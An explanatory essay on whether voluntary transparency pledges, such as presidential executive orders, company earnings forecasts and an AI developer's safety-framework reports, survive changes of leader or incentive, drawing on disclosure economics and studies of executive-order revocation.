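# How durable voluntary transparency commitments are when leaders or incentives change

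## What a voluntary transparency commitment is, and how one can end

A voluntary transparency commitment is a public promise to publish information, regularly or on a stated occasion, when no law requires it. Both governments and companies make such promises. A president may order a yearly count of civilians killed in air strikes, a clothing firm may name its factories, and an AI developer may promise to release a system card (a report on tests, abilities, limits and safeguards) with each new model. Sooner or later, the person who made the promise leaves or keeping it becomes expensive. Durability is the extent to which disclosure continues after such a change, on time and with the same scope and quality. The successor is whoever inherits the commitment, whether a president, minister, owner, chief executive or board.

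Suppose a city's water company promises to publish, every quarter, the lead reading from every school tap it serves. No law requires this, so the company can stop. By contrast, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires US banks to reveal where they lend. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) describes how the banking industry opposed that law before and after it passed. Banks still had to publish the information, and Congress later expanded what they had to reveal.

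A commitment can be voluntary for one part of a government and compulsory for another. A US president chooses whether to sign an executive order, a written directive to federal agencies, but the order has the force of law for the agencies that receive it.

### Promises to publish and promises about conduct

The water company might also promise to shut off any tap that tests above a set level. That is a promise about conduct, and the company can keep either this promise or the promise to publish while breaking the other. The same is true of an AI developer that promises to publish its test results and to pause work if the results are bad.

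Those who make commitments often put both kinds into one document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy also lists safety measures for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", and the company firmly commits only to publishing them and publicly grading itself on them.

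An organization can drop a promise about its conduct while still promising to disclose information, or do the reverse. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the February 2026 version dropped an earlier promise to pause and added the Risk Reports. In 2019, the White House revoked the section of a 2016 order that required a yearly count of people killed in certain US strikes, but kept the order's other sections, on protecting civilians.

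Tying the two together can distort the measurement, because if a high lead reading obliges the water company to shut the tap, its managers have a reason to take the sample somewhere else. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made a similar argument for its rewrite: a model that crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that one had. The argument seems right as far as it goes, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to drop the expensive half of its promise.

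### What a disclosure can rest on

The table runs from the weakest support to the strongest, judged by what formally has to happen before the disclosure may end.

| Support | Who can end it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Whoever holds the office | Stop following it |
| Published company policy | Management or the board | Approve a new text |
| Pledge to a government | The company that gave it | Withdraw it, or just stop, and put up with the government's displeasure |
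| Executive order | The sitting president | Sign another order |
| Contract | Both parties together, or one of them where the terms allow | Agree on a change, use an exit in the terms, or wait for the contract to run out |
| Statute (a law passed by a legislature) | The legislature | Pass a repeal; in the US this takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house against a veto |

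Custom is weak partly because it may never have been written down. Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, define informal norms as regular behaviour without the status of law, which most people in a group follow and expect others to approve of. Without an authoritative text, it is hard to say exactly what a custom requires, and so whether anyone has broken it. Breaking a custom can also lead to a stronger rule. Franklin Roosevelt's third and fourth terms broke the custom, dating back to George Washington, that presidents serve no more than two terms, and the Twenty-Second Amendment soon made that limit law.

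A company policy at least has a text, and sometimes a procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, and the company must post the new version by the day it takes effect. The company itself designed all of these arrangements. Outsiders can easily think such a policy is more binding than it is. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

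A pledge to a government adds a powerful audience. But unless a law or contract backs the pledge, the government can only complain or apply pressure by other means if the pledge is broken, and a new government may not want to.

A US president is generally free to amend, repeal or replace any earlier executive order, according to *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. The briefing's example involves a kind of disclosure. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009. While an order requiring disclosure is in force, though, agency staff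 have to keep publishing until a new order changes the policy.

A contract gives a second party the right to sue, but often no one else has that right, including the readers of the report. The two parties can also release each other from the contract.

Once a promise becomes a statute, it is no longer voluntary, and ending it takes another statute. Congress has done this. In 1997 it required an annual report on counterterrorism spending, and in 2002 it repealed the requirement, according to notes to the US Code on the legal database Counsel Stack. Congress also passed the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act in 1995.

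Statutes usually define reporting duties precisely. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) examined more than 3,000 reporting requirements that a single Congress enacted in 2017 and 2018. Most specified the report's contents, the responsible official, the recipient, the deadline and whether the report was to recur. But nobody keeps a complete list of the reports that agencies owe or have sent, so it can be hard to tell whether a given report arrived, or arrived on time. Some reports that do arrive contain less than the law required.

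This ranking reflects formal strength and should not be read as a ranking of results. Gould (2021), in *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, argues that non-binding codes or a government branch's own internal rules may sometimes work better than a statute that courts enforce. Gould adds that codification is better suited to norms that resemble rules than to norms that resemble standards. For disclosure, "Publish by 1 May" is a rule, and a court could tell whether an agency had obeyed it. Anthropic's stated intention to be "direct, candid, and informative" in its Risk Reports is a standard, and it is hard to see what a statute would add.

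Some promises also include terms for ending or weakening them. An expiry clause ends a promise on a set date or when a stated event occurs. For example, the water company might promise to publish only until a national register of water quality opens. An escape clause lets whoever made the promise do less in stated circumstances, such as when neighbouring water companies publish nothing. A successor who inherits either clause may be able to stop, or do less, without breaking the promise.

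### Four ways of ending or weakening a commitment

Where the text offers no exit, a commitment can still give way by four routes.

- *Revocation* ends it openly, by a formal decision. The water company's new chief executive announces that the quarterly report will cease in June.
- *Lapse* ends it through silence, with no formal decision. The spring report fails to appear and nobody at the company mentions it.
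- *Rewriting* keeps the commitment in name but changes the text so that it requires less, or something else. The company's website now promises "periodic" readings from "representative" taps.
- *Thinning* keeps the publication going while the staff, data or detail behind it shrinks. The report arrives every quarter, but two of the three chemists have left and it gives one average per district.

Revocation is the easiest ending to notice because someone announces it. Only readers who know when a publication is due will notice a lapse, and an organization that promised to publish "regularly" can stop for a year before anyone can prove it broke the commitment.

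People can spot a rewritten commitment by comparing the old text with the new, if the old text is still available. On a page that keeps every version of its policy from 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month interval had ended, and that the next version lengthened the interval to six months. The testing rule was a promise about conduct rather than transparency, but it is a clear example of rewriting, and outsiders know about it because the company recorded it.

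Thinning is the hardest to detect because the title and publication date stay the same, while the cuts are to staffing and to data that few outsiders look at.

Chafetz and Pozen argue that, under certain plausible conditions, the decomposition of a norm is more worrying than its destruction. By decomposition they mean that officials reinterpret the norm step by step, leaving it with less and less force while claiming to comply throughout, whereas destruction means that somebody openly flouts it. They were writing about constitutional customs, but the point applies fairly well to transparency commitments, because people can see and protest the withdrawal of a report, while one that is still published with less in it looks as if the commitment has been kept.

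Bauer and Knill classify the dismantling of public policies by whether politicians decide to dismantle them and whether they hide or display what they are doing. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, apply this scheme to European environmental law between 1992 and 2016. Revocation corresponds to "active dismantling" in this scheme. Lapse is close to "dismantling by default", although that category mainly covers rules that become less effective because nobody adjusts them to new conditions.

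The scheme also includes "arena shifting", in which politicians move a policy to another body. A report that seems to have ended may have moved to a different office, perhaps one with a smaller budget. In symbolic dismantling, another category, politicians announce cuts that never come. Gravey and Jordan say European environmental law survived partly because early attempts to dismantle it were only symbolic. An announcement that a disclosure will end is therefore weak evidence that it ended, and confirming it requires checking whether the next report appears.

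Ending a commitment by any of these routes does not take back what readers already have. The letter in which the White House told Congress of the 2019 revocation is still online, on an archived site with a National Archives banner that describes the material as "frozen in time". A publisher can take down its own pages, so old reports are safest where somebody else holds copies. A successor controls whether new reports appear, and for many uses those matter most. Old lead readings, for example, cannot show whether pipes installed last summer helped.

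### Measuring durability

A simple test is to compare the last full report from before a change with the reports due in the year or two after it. The comparison checks whether the information is still published, whether it comes out on time, whether it covers the same things, and whether the figures are as detailed and reliable as before.

Fung and colleagues judge legally required disclosure systems over time by how much people use the information, its accuracy and quality, and how its scope compares with the scope of the problem. Use is a poor test of whether a publisher kept a promise, because it also depends on readers. Lateness is not one of their measures, but it should be included when publication has no legal deadline. Scope is worth keeping as a second check. If the city opens twenty new schools and the water company keeps reporting on the old list, the company has kept its promise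 as worded, but its report covers a smaller share of the problem.

The test works best on promises with definite terms. Anthropic has to publish its report within a stated interval, describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, include every publicly released model and some internal ones, and say where it has redacted text. An outsider can check most of this, but not whether the company left out an internal model it should have included.

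The four answers are better recorded separately than added into one score. If the water company's report still covers all the schools but appears six weeks late, with district averages in place of readings, it passes on two counts and fails on two. That total would not show that a parent can no longer find the readings for a particular school.

It also matters whether the leader or the incentives changed before the disclosure did. The union notices are a clear case of a change of leader, since the policy flipped each time the presidency passed to the other party. Incentives can also change under the leader who made the promise. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite by what rival developers might do, and did not mention a new leader. Often both change together, as when a firm loses money and is bought by a new owner who finds the report too expensive. The ending alone doesn't show which change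 was responsible. The distinction matters because some protections work only against a successor. If the water company's founder stops the report in the year that a lawyer first quotes it in court, a rule that bound only later chief executives would have made no difference.

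## Why a successor may stop publishing

A new chief executive may stop publishing a water company's quarterly report on lead in its water even with nothing to hide. The company pays the whole cost of the report, while thousands of parents benefit. Most of those parents have never met, and few would notice if one report were missing.

Fung and colleagues see the same imbalance behind most disclosure laws. They draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote in 1980 that when a rule burdens a few and spreads its benefits over many, the few have strong reasons to organize against it and the many have weak reasons to defend it. Such laws tend to pass only when a scandal or disaster briefly draws public attention to the problem. Once attention moves on, the disclosers are still organized to oppose the law, but the people who read the disclosures are still not organized to defend it.

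### Why some disclosure systems improve and others decay

Pressure for disclosure can fade quickly, as it did in the US debate over hospital errors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year and called for public reports of serious errors. Two weeks later, 51% of poll respondents had heard of the study. President Clinton backed national action, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Within months the main associations of doctors and hospitals opposed hospital-by-hospital reports, few groups kept pressing on patients' behalf, and the bills stalled.

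Of the six US cases that Fung and colleagues study, this was the least successful. The disclosure of company finances and of mortgage lending did best. The mortgage law passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45, and at first banks did not have to report the race of borrowers or the applications they refused. It became more successful with the help of a second law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which required banks to meet the credit needs of the communities where they operated. Regulators could then consider a bank's lending record before approving a merger, and local groups could use the disclosed figures to oppose one. In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused a merger on these grounds.

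A 1959 law requires US labour unions to publish their accounts so that members can spot corruption. The accounts had no second use, and they barely improved in 40 years. For decades, a member who wanted to read them had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page. In 1997, when the law covered 13 million members, the Labor Department answered 8,000 requests for the reports. Few unions had an internal group, independent of the leadership, that might have pressed for more. Factories' reports on toxic releases and the nutrition labels on food fall between union accounts and disclosures that do have a second use.

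From these cases, Fung and colleagues name three conditions for a system to last: organized groups that act for readers, information that readers can understand and compare, and at least some disclosers who gain from publishing. They also suggest ways to improve the odds, such as giving readers' groups a role as auditors or advisers, enforcing the duty to disclose, linking it to other laws (as happened with mortgages) and helping buyers and investors use the information in their decisions. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil later charted fifteen US policies by how many disclosers benefited and how strong the readers' groups were, and concluded that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve.

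The conditions fit the cases well, partly because they came from those cases. All the cases are laws or proposed laws, and the outcome studied was whether a system improved, which is a higher bar than whether it survived. Ending a law takes a legislative vote, but a chief executive can drop a voluntary report without asking its opponents or supporters, so the imbalance between disclosers and readers probably matters more for voluntary reports.

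### A model of the decision

Fung and colleagues describe disclosers as weighing the benefits of publishing, including the penalties they avoid, against the costs. A small model makes this easier to follow. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A leader keeps publishing when

b + p × L ≥ c

where b is the leader's own benefit from publishing, c is the cost, p is the chance that somebody notices if publication stops, and L is what the leader loses if somebody does.

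The benefit b may come from pride, a reputation for candour, or a belief that parents ought to know. Because b is personal, it is the term most likely to fall when the leader changes. Organized readers raise p and L.

The cost c covers more than staff time. *Full Disclosure* notes that computers have made data cheaper to gather, but disclosers face larger costs from what competitors and political opponents may do with it. Founders can easily misjudge c. When Congress tightened company reporting after the Enron accounting scandal, the US securities regulator first estimated an average extra cost of $90,000, but later estimates were many times higher.

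Suppose the lead report costs 10. The founder, who campaigned for it, gets a benefit of 8 from publishing it. If the report stopped, there is an even chance that somebody would notice, which would cause a loss of 10. Publishing is therefore worth 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 to the founder, which is more than the cost of 10, so the founder publishes. For the successor, the report is somebody else's achievement, and the benefit is only 2. Publishing is then worth only 7, so the successor ends the report, although its cost and its readers are the same as before.

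If a statute requires the report, an official expects it on a fixed date, which raises p to 0.8, and a fine raises L to 20. For the same successor, the left side becomes 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 18, and publishing is again the better choice.

But the successor can also publish less. Suppose a thin report, with district averages in place of readings for each tap, costs 6 and brings half the benefit, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody notices the omission. If somebody does, the loss is the same as for publishing nothing. The table gives the net result of each choice, and the leader picks the choice with the highest.

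| Leader | Full report | Thin report | No report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 8 − 10 = −2 | 4 − 6 − 1 = −3 | −5 | Full |
| Successor, no statute | 2 − 10 = −8 | 1 − 6 − 1 = −6 | −5 | None |
| Same successor, statute | 2 − 10 = −8 | 1 − 6 − 2 = −7 | −16 | Thin |

The statute penalized publishing nothing but did little to penalize a poor report, so the successor now publishes a thinner report instead of openly stopping. A larger fine for publishing nothing would not help, since the successor is already publishing something. Making thin reports riskier would help. In this example, the successor goes back to the full report once the chance of being caught rises above 15%, or once the loss from being caught rises above 30.

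When Fung and colleagues examined the US system for reporting toxic releases, the penalties for failing to report were high, but nobody systematically audited the figures. Companies estimated their releases by methods they could change without notice. Reported releases fell by 45.5% between 1988 and 1999. Much of that drop may be real, but without audits it is hard to tell how much came from cleaner factories and how much from changes in estimation methods.

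A legal duty to publish can also reduce how much data is collected. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews economic models in which sellers who must reveal whatever they find investigate less. Its example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish all of them. The water company could likewise take fewer readings if it had to publish every one.

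A statute that raises neither p nor L by much may not produce even a thin report. A government audit in 2000 estimated that 25% of unions failed to file their accounts properly each year, and inspections were rare. *Full Disclosure* reports worse compliance with a 1988 law that requires larger employers to warn workers of mass layoffs and plant closures. Workers could enforce that law only by suing, and in 2001 employers gave notice in 717 of the 1,974 cases that qualified, about 36%.

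### When competitors stay silent

The harm a firm risks by publishing also depends on how many of its rivals publish. Suppose five clothing firms each publish a list of their factories. If only one did, its rivals could use the list to approach its suppliers, and journalists looking for a bad factory would have only that list to search. Assume the harm to a firm is 12 units when no rival publishes, and 1 unit less for each rival that does. With all five lists public, the harm to each firm is 8 units.

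For four of the firms, b + p × L comes to 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5, so all four are willing to publish. Then a new owner buys the fifth firm and takes down its list. This raises the cost for the others to 9, so the firm at 8.5 stops publishing. The cost then rises to 10 and the firm at 9.5 stops, and when it reaches 11 the firm at 10.5 stops. The last firm faces the full cost of 12 and stops too. All four stop publishing even though their leaders, and those leaders' convictions, have not changed.

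The process can run in the other direction. A founder willing to pay 12 could start publishing alone, and each of the other firms would then find it worthwhile to follow. Something like this happened in the US after Coca-Cola announced in 2002 that it would count executives' stock options as an expense. The change lowered its reported profit but appealed to investors worried by the accounting scandals, and other companies followed. Fung and colleagues saw the same pattern among political candidates who revealed more about their donations than the law required because their opponents had done so.

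Rivals may prefer not to publish even when publishing costs them nothing. Hotz and Xiao (2009) show that better-informed customers can become quicker to switch between products, which forces firms to cut prices. In some markets, even a firm with a good product therefore does better if nobody discloses. Dranove and Jin note that a manufacturer whose cigarettes were less harmful than its rivals' would still hesitate to publish the comparison, because news about long-term harm would put people off smoking altogether.

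An escape clause that refers to competitors makes the promise itself depend on what they do. When rivals don't publish, c rises, and the clause lowers L at the same time. Anthropic made a related argument about competitors when it rewrote its safety framework in 2026.

### Why silence should look like bad news

However, economists have argued that if readers assume the worst about anyone who stops publishing, an organization with decent figures should never stop.

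Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used a box of apples to explain why a seller does best to disclose everything. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. They should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Since buyers assume the lowest number that a vague statement allows, the seller does best to give the exact count.

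Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

By this reasoning, parents whose water company stops publishing should assume that their tap water contains very high levels of lead. If the company changes its promise and reports only that every school is "below the legal limit", they should assume that some schools are barely below it. In the model above, L would be so large that only a company with terrible figures would stop publishing.

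In practice, many organizations with unremarkable figures publish nothing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, and several are doubtful for voluntary reports. One is that publishing is free. When it is costly, only organizations with good enough figures publish, so a silent hospital may be average. Another is that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested this. One player held private information and could reveal it to another or keep quiet. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback. On average, the informed players correctly predicted how the others would respond.

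Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. A parent who never knew that a report was due in April cannot conclude anything from its absence in May, so letting the commitment lapse is safer for the successor than revoking it. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer allows for this but never learns the rest. Someone reading a thin report is in roughly the same position.

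A change of leader weakens the argument further because it gives readers an innocent explanation for a missing report. Suppose lead readings are bad in one quarter out of five. The founder would cancel nine in ten bad reports but only one in ten good ones, so when a report is missing, there is a 69% chance that the readings were bad. The successor dislikes reports in general and would cancel nine in ten bad ones and six in ten good ones, which lowers the chance to 27%. If readers reason like this, a successor with something to hide has reason to stop publishing early, while people can still attribute the decision to a new manager's preferences.

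Readers also need some way to act on their suspicion. Buyers can offer less for the apples, and investors can sell when a company stops forecasting its earnings. People who read a government's count of civilians killed in air strikes can't pay less or sell. Some can vote against the government, but few are likely to do so over a missing report. The argument that silence reveals bad news is therefore weakest for many of the government disclosures that most need protecting.

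### Promises that are better to make than to keep

Founders can face the same temptation as their successors. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when it has to be carried out. The water company wins trust on the day it announces the lead report, and perhaps the city council shelves a plan to regulate the company. By the time the reports are due, the company has already had much of the benefit, so b has dropped even though the founder is still in charge.

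*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example of why someone might still welcome a binding duty to report. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and can choose how to investigate, but must by law report the result in full.

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best option is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions. Without the duty to report truthfully, the prosecutor would describe every result as incriminating. The judge would learn nothing from the reports and, with the chance of guilt still at 30%, would acquit everybody.

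The duty therefore gains the prosecutor 60 convictions, but in the 40 cases where the investigation clears the defendant, the prosecutor would rather be free of it. A company that promises to publish its test results faces a similar temptation when the results are bad, and no law holds it to the promise. Readers who anticipate this will discount the promise from the start, even if the founders fully intend to keep it. Such founders have a reason to bind themselves by contract or to support a statute. A binding duty would not fully solve the problem, since the prosecutor reports everything truthfully and still gets 30 innocent people convicted by choosing the test.

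Some leaders will never promise to publish because they foresee having bad results to report. Dranove and Jin cite work by Grubb on sellers who withhold good figures now for fear of having to publish worse ones later. Judging a commitment's design only by how long promises last is therefore risky. A promise that is very hard to escape may last for decades, but fewer leaders will make it, and those who do will probably promise less.

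### When stopping is the right decision

The model uses the leader's benefit, which may have little to do with the public's. A vain leader may keep publishing a useless report, and a successor may be right to stop.

In early 2002 the Bush administration introduced a colour-coded ranking of the terrorist threat. When officials raised the level, millions of people did not know what to do, and the ranking soon became a joke for late-night comedians. *Full Disclosure* warns that many people and organizations came to ignore it, which could have been disastrous if a real warning had come. Continuing such a disclosure unchanged would count as perfect durability, even though it would do little good.

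Other disclosures mislead because readers mistake a narrow measure for a broad one. The early toxic release reports gave the total weight of chemicals without accounting for how toxic they were. A factory that replaced a lot of a mild chemical with a little of a very dangerous one would have appeared to improve. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that gave hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients. They also cite a model by Jovanovic in which sellers stay silent only because publishing is expensive, and forcing them to publish leaves society worse off.

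These are good reasons to let successors change what they publish, but a successor with bad figures would give the same reasons. A successor who claims to have found a better measure can publish the old and new figures side by side for a year. That adds little to the cost of running the report, and it lets parents see whether the new method is more accurate or just makes the water look cleaner. Fung and colleagues recommend periodic reviews in which the public can take part. For a voluntary report, it would help if the founder set the date of the first review when making the promise, so that a successor who wanted changes would have to argue for them in front of the people who use the figures.

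## How often disclosures and orders end when leaders change

To measure how often successors stop publishing, researchers need a list of promises and a record of what became of each. Two sources are long enough to count from, though neither is ideal. The US government keeps tables showing which executive orders presidents later revoked or changed, but most of those orders have nothing to do with disclosure. Financial databases record which companies publish forecasts of their own profits, but forecasts are an unusual kind of disclosure because they describe something that hasn't happened yet.

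### Most executive orders stay on the books

In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) traced nearly 6,500 orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents had revoked only about a quarter of them. More than half of the revocations were by presidents of the same party as the signer, and 29% were by the president who had signed the order.

Many revocations only clear out outdated orders. In the supplement to the article, Lowande and Poznansky point out that a single order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in the data up to 2013. The White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive", and newspapers reported the record number, but hardly any policy changed. Without Reagan's order, the share of orders that presidents have revoked falls from about 25% to about 19%.

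A count of revocations also misses orders that presidents changed without revoking them. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and "superseded" 9%, with some orders falling into more than one category. "Superseded" can mean anything from a small change to a complete replacement. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order, so most were fairly small, but a small amendment can remove the only part that matters to readers. In 2019, the president revoked only the section of an order that required the yearly casualty count, so a tally of orders revoked in full would leave that order out.

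### How researchers measure the lifespan of an order

Simple counts of revoked orders ignore how long each order has been open to revocation. By 2013, twelve later presidents had had the chance to revoke an order from 1940, but none had had the chance to revoke one from 2012. Researchers can't leave out the orders still in force, because the remaining sample would contain only orders that had ended. They also can't treat the surviving orders as if they had ended on the last day of the study.

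Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, avoids this problem by looking at each year separately. For each year, it calculates the hazard, which is the share of orders in force at the start of the year that ended during it.

Suppose 100 water companies promise to publish lead readings, and 10 stop in the first year. The hazard is the share of companies still publishing at the start of a year that stop during it, so the first-year hazard is 10%. In the second year, 30 of the remaining 90 companies get a new chief executive, and 12 of those 30 stop, a hazard of 40%. Of the 60 that keep their chief executive, 6 stop, a hazard of 10%. The hazard is four times as high under a new chief executive. Researchers count a company that is still publishing when the study ends in every year they observed it, so they don't have to guess when it will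 stop.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied this method to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. The results supported the theory that how long an order lasts depends partly on features fixed at signing and partly on the political climate afterwards. Orders that came out of conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes this to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

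These results depend heavily on the choice of control variables. Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data and found errors, including 65 orders whose revocation the data attributed to the wrong president. Correcting the errors made little difference. But they could produce a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect for each of the main political factors by adding or dropping controls. The most stable result was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

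One problem is that the method treats every order as a separate case, so a single decision by Reagan in 1986 counts as more than 360 cases. When Thrower excluded that decision as a check, the main effects weakened.

Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. On average, presidents revoked 11% of orders in that period. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was signed. The 11% includes terms in which the presidency stayed with the same party, but most orders survived the next term even after a change of party.

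That was the pattern up to 2021. The table shows how many of a predecessor's orders each new president revoked in the first year after the White House changed parties. The first three counts come from *Between Two Fires* and the last from The Washington Times (2026).

| New president | Predecessor | Orders revoked |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | Bill Clinton | 25 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | George W. Bush | 9 |
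| Donald Trump, 2017 | Barack Obama | 11 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | Joe Biden | 104 |

Obama signed 276 orders and Biden 162, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year* (2025). Trump therefore revoked about 4% of Obama's orders in 2017 and about 64% of Biden's in 2025. A newspaper and a political scientist may count slightly differently, but no difference in counting would explain a gap that large. A prediction about Biden's orders based on the long-run average would have been badly wrong.

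### Outcomes that a successor cannot undo

Some orders are much less attractive to revoke than others. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between a policy, which directs what the government does from now on, and an outcome, which has already happened. Revoking an order sends a signal to the president's supporters and may also change outcomes. If the outcome can no longer change, revoking the order only sends the signal, so a busy president has less reason to revoke it.

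To test this, the researchers classed an order as hard to undo if it released assets or information, moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a particular purpose. About 41% of orders qualified. Presidents revoked 21% of these and 30% of the rest, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap was 6.6 points when the researchers looked only at the next term and controlled for political conditions.

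They use surplus military equipment as an example. In 2015 Obama recalled some equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. In Michigan, the recalled vehicles were used as targets at a National Guard site. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but that could not bring back vehicles that had been destroyed, and by the end of 2018 the value of controlled equipment in circulation had fallen from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion.

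The 9-point gap should be read with some caution because an order that transfers land is complete once the land changes hands, and may go unrevoked only for that reason. The researchers also judged orders by their wording and assumed that officials had carried them out. For 63% of the orders, they relied on matching phrases in the titles.

The idea still applies well to disclosure. Lowande and Poznansky list the release of classified information among outcomes that are hard to undo, and note that a government cannot make declassified information secret again. Officials can reclassify the documents, but that achieves little once the public has seen them.

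A duty to publish every year differs from a past disclosure because someone still has to produce the next report. Under the researchers' coding rules, an order that gives a reporting duty to a cabinet secretary counts as reversible, while one that creates a new declassification centre counts as hard to undo. Most orders for regular reports would probably fall into the reversible group, 30% of which presidents revoked.

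This gives a founder who distrusts the next leader a reason to publish early. If the water company has ten years of lead readings on file, it can release them all on the first day instead of one year at a time, and no successor can take them back.

### Orders that remain in force but change little

An order can also remain in force without anyone carrying it out. In January 2009, on his second day in office, Obama ordered the Guantanamo Bay prison closed within a year, but it was still open when he left office eight years later. Lowande and Poznansky attribute this partly to earlier decisions that Obama could not reverse. For example, interrogators had used coercion, which made some of the evidence hard to use in court.

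Agencies also differ in how readily they follow orders. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* examines 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004 and finds that agencies were more likely to respond when the order was specific and they had the capacity to comply. Agencies more insulated from presidential control were less responsive to orders the White House had drafted without them. Thrower mentions preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that orders last longer when agencies spend more time drafting them. If both findings hold for disclosure, a president who wants a report to continue should let the staff who will compile it help write the order.

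The government's tables record only formal decisions, so they don't show when a report stopped appearing or became much less detailed. The share of orders that no president revoked, 75%, is therefore closer to an upper limit on the survival rate of regular reports than to an estimate of it.

### Companies that stop forecasting their profits

Many US companies publish a forecast of their profit for the coming quarter, called earnings guidance. No law requires these forecasts. Companies issue them often enough, and enough analysts follow them, that researchers can tell when a company skips one.

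Brochet, Faurel and McVay (2011), in *Manager-Specific Effects on Earnings Guidance*, studied forecasts from 2001 to 2008 and identified 850 changes of chief executive and 1,143 changes of finance chief, mostly at larger companies. Among companies that had published forecasts in at least four of the previous eight quarters, 63% published one in the quarter after a change of executive. The change doesn't account for all of the other 37%, since a company could meet this definition while skipping half its quarters.

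The drop in forecasting lasted at least two years after a new chief executive arrived and about two quarters after a new finance chief did. Brochet and colleagues conclude that chief executives help decide whether the company forecasts at all, while finance chiefs help prepare or discuss the figures and need time to learn the business. A new finance chief lowered the chance of a forecast in the next quarter by about 7%, and by more than 13% if the newcomer had never issued one before. The forecasts that did appear were also less precise, especially when the finance chief came from outside. This mild thinning of disclosure may have had more to do with inexperience than with reluctance.

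New chief executives with forecasting experience tended to publish more forecasts than before, and the increase lasted at least two years. So a founder who wants a disclosure to continue has reason to care who becomes the next chief executive. Given the finance chiefs' pause, one missed report soon after a change of leader is weak evidence that the commitment has ended.

Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, studied 222 companies that had forecast regularly but then published no quarterly forecast for a year, and compared them with 676 that continued. The study covered 2002 to early 2005. The main database suggested that 353 companies had stopped, but a search of news reports showed that 94 of those had published a forecast during the time they appeared to have stopped. Relying on the database alone would therefore have overstated the number of companies that stopped.

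Only 26 of the 222 companies announced that they were ending their forecasts, and the rest stopped without an announcement. Twelve of the 26 said profits were hard to predict and 10 said they wanted to focus on the long term, but none cited poor results. Yet in the year before they stopped, the shares of the 222 companies had trailed the market by 24 percentage points on average, while the shares of companies that kept forecasting had roughly matched it. By October 2006, 68 of the 222 had started forecasting again, typically after about six quarters.

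Companies and their supporters often said that other information about the future would replace the forecasts. Houston and colleagues checked this for 97 of the companies by coding their press releases, regulatory filings and conference calls. After the forecasts stopped, 46 companies made fewer forward-looking statements of other kinds, 30 made more and 21 made the same number.

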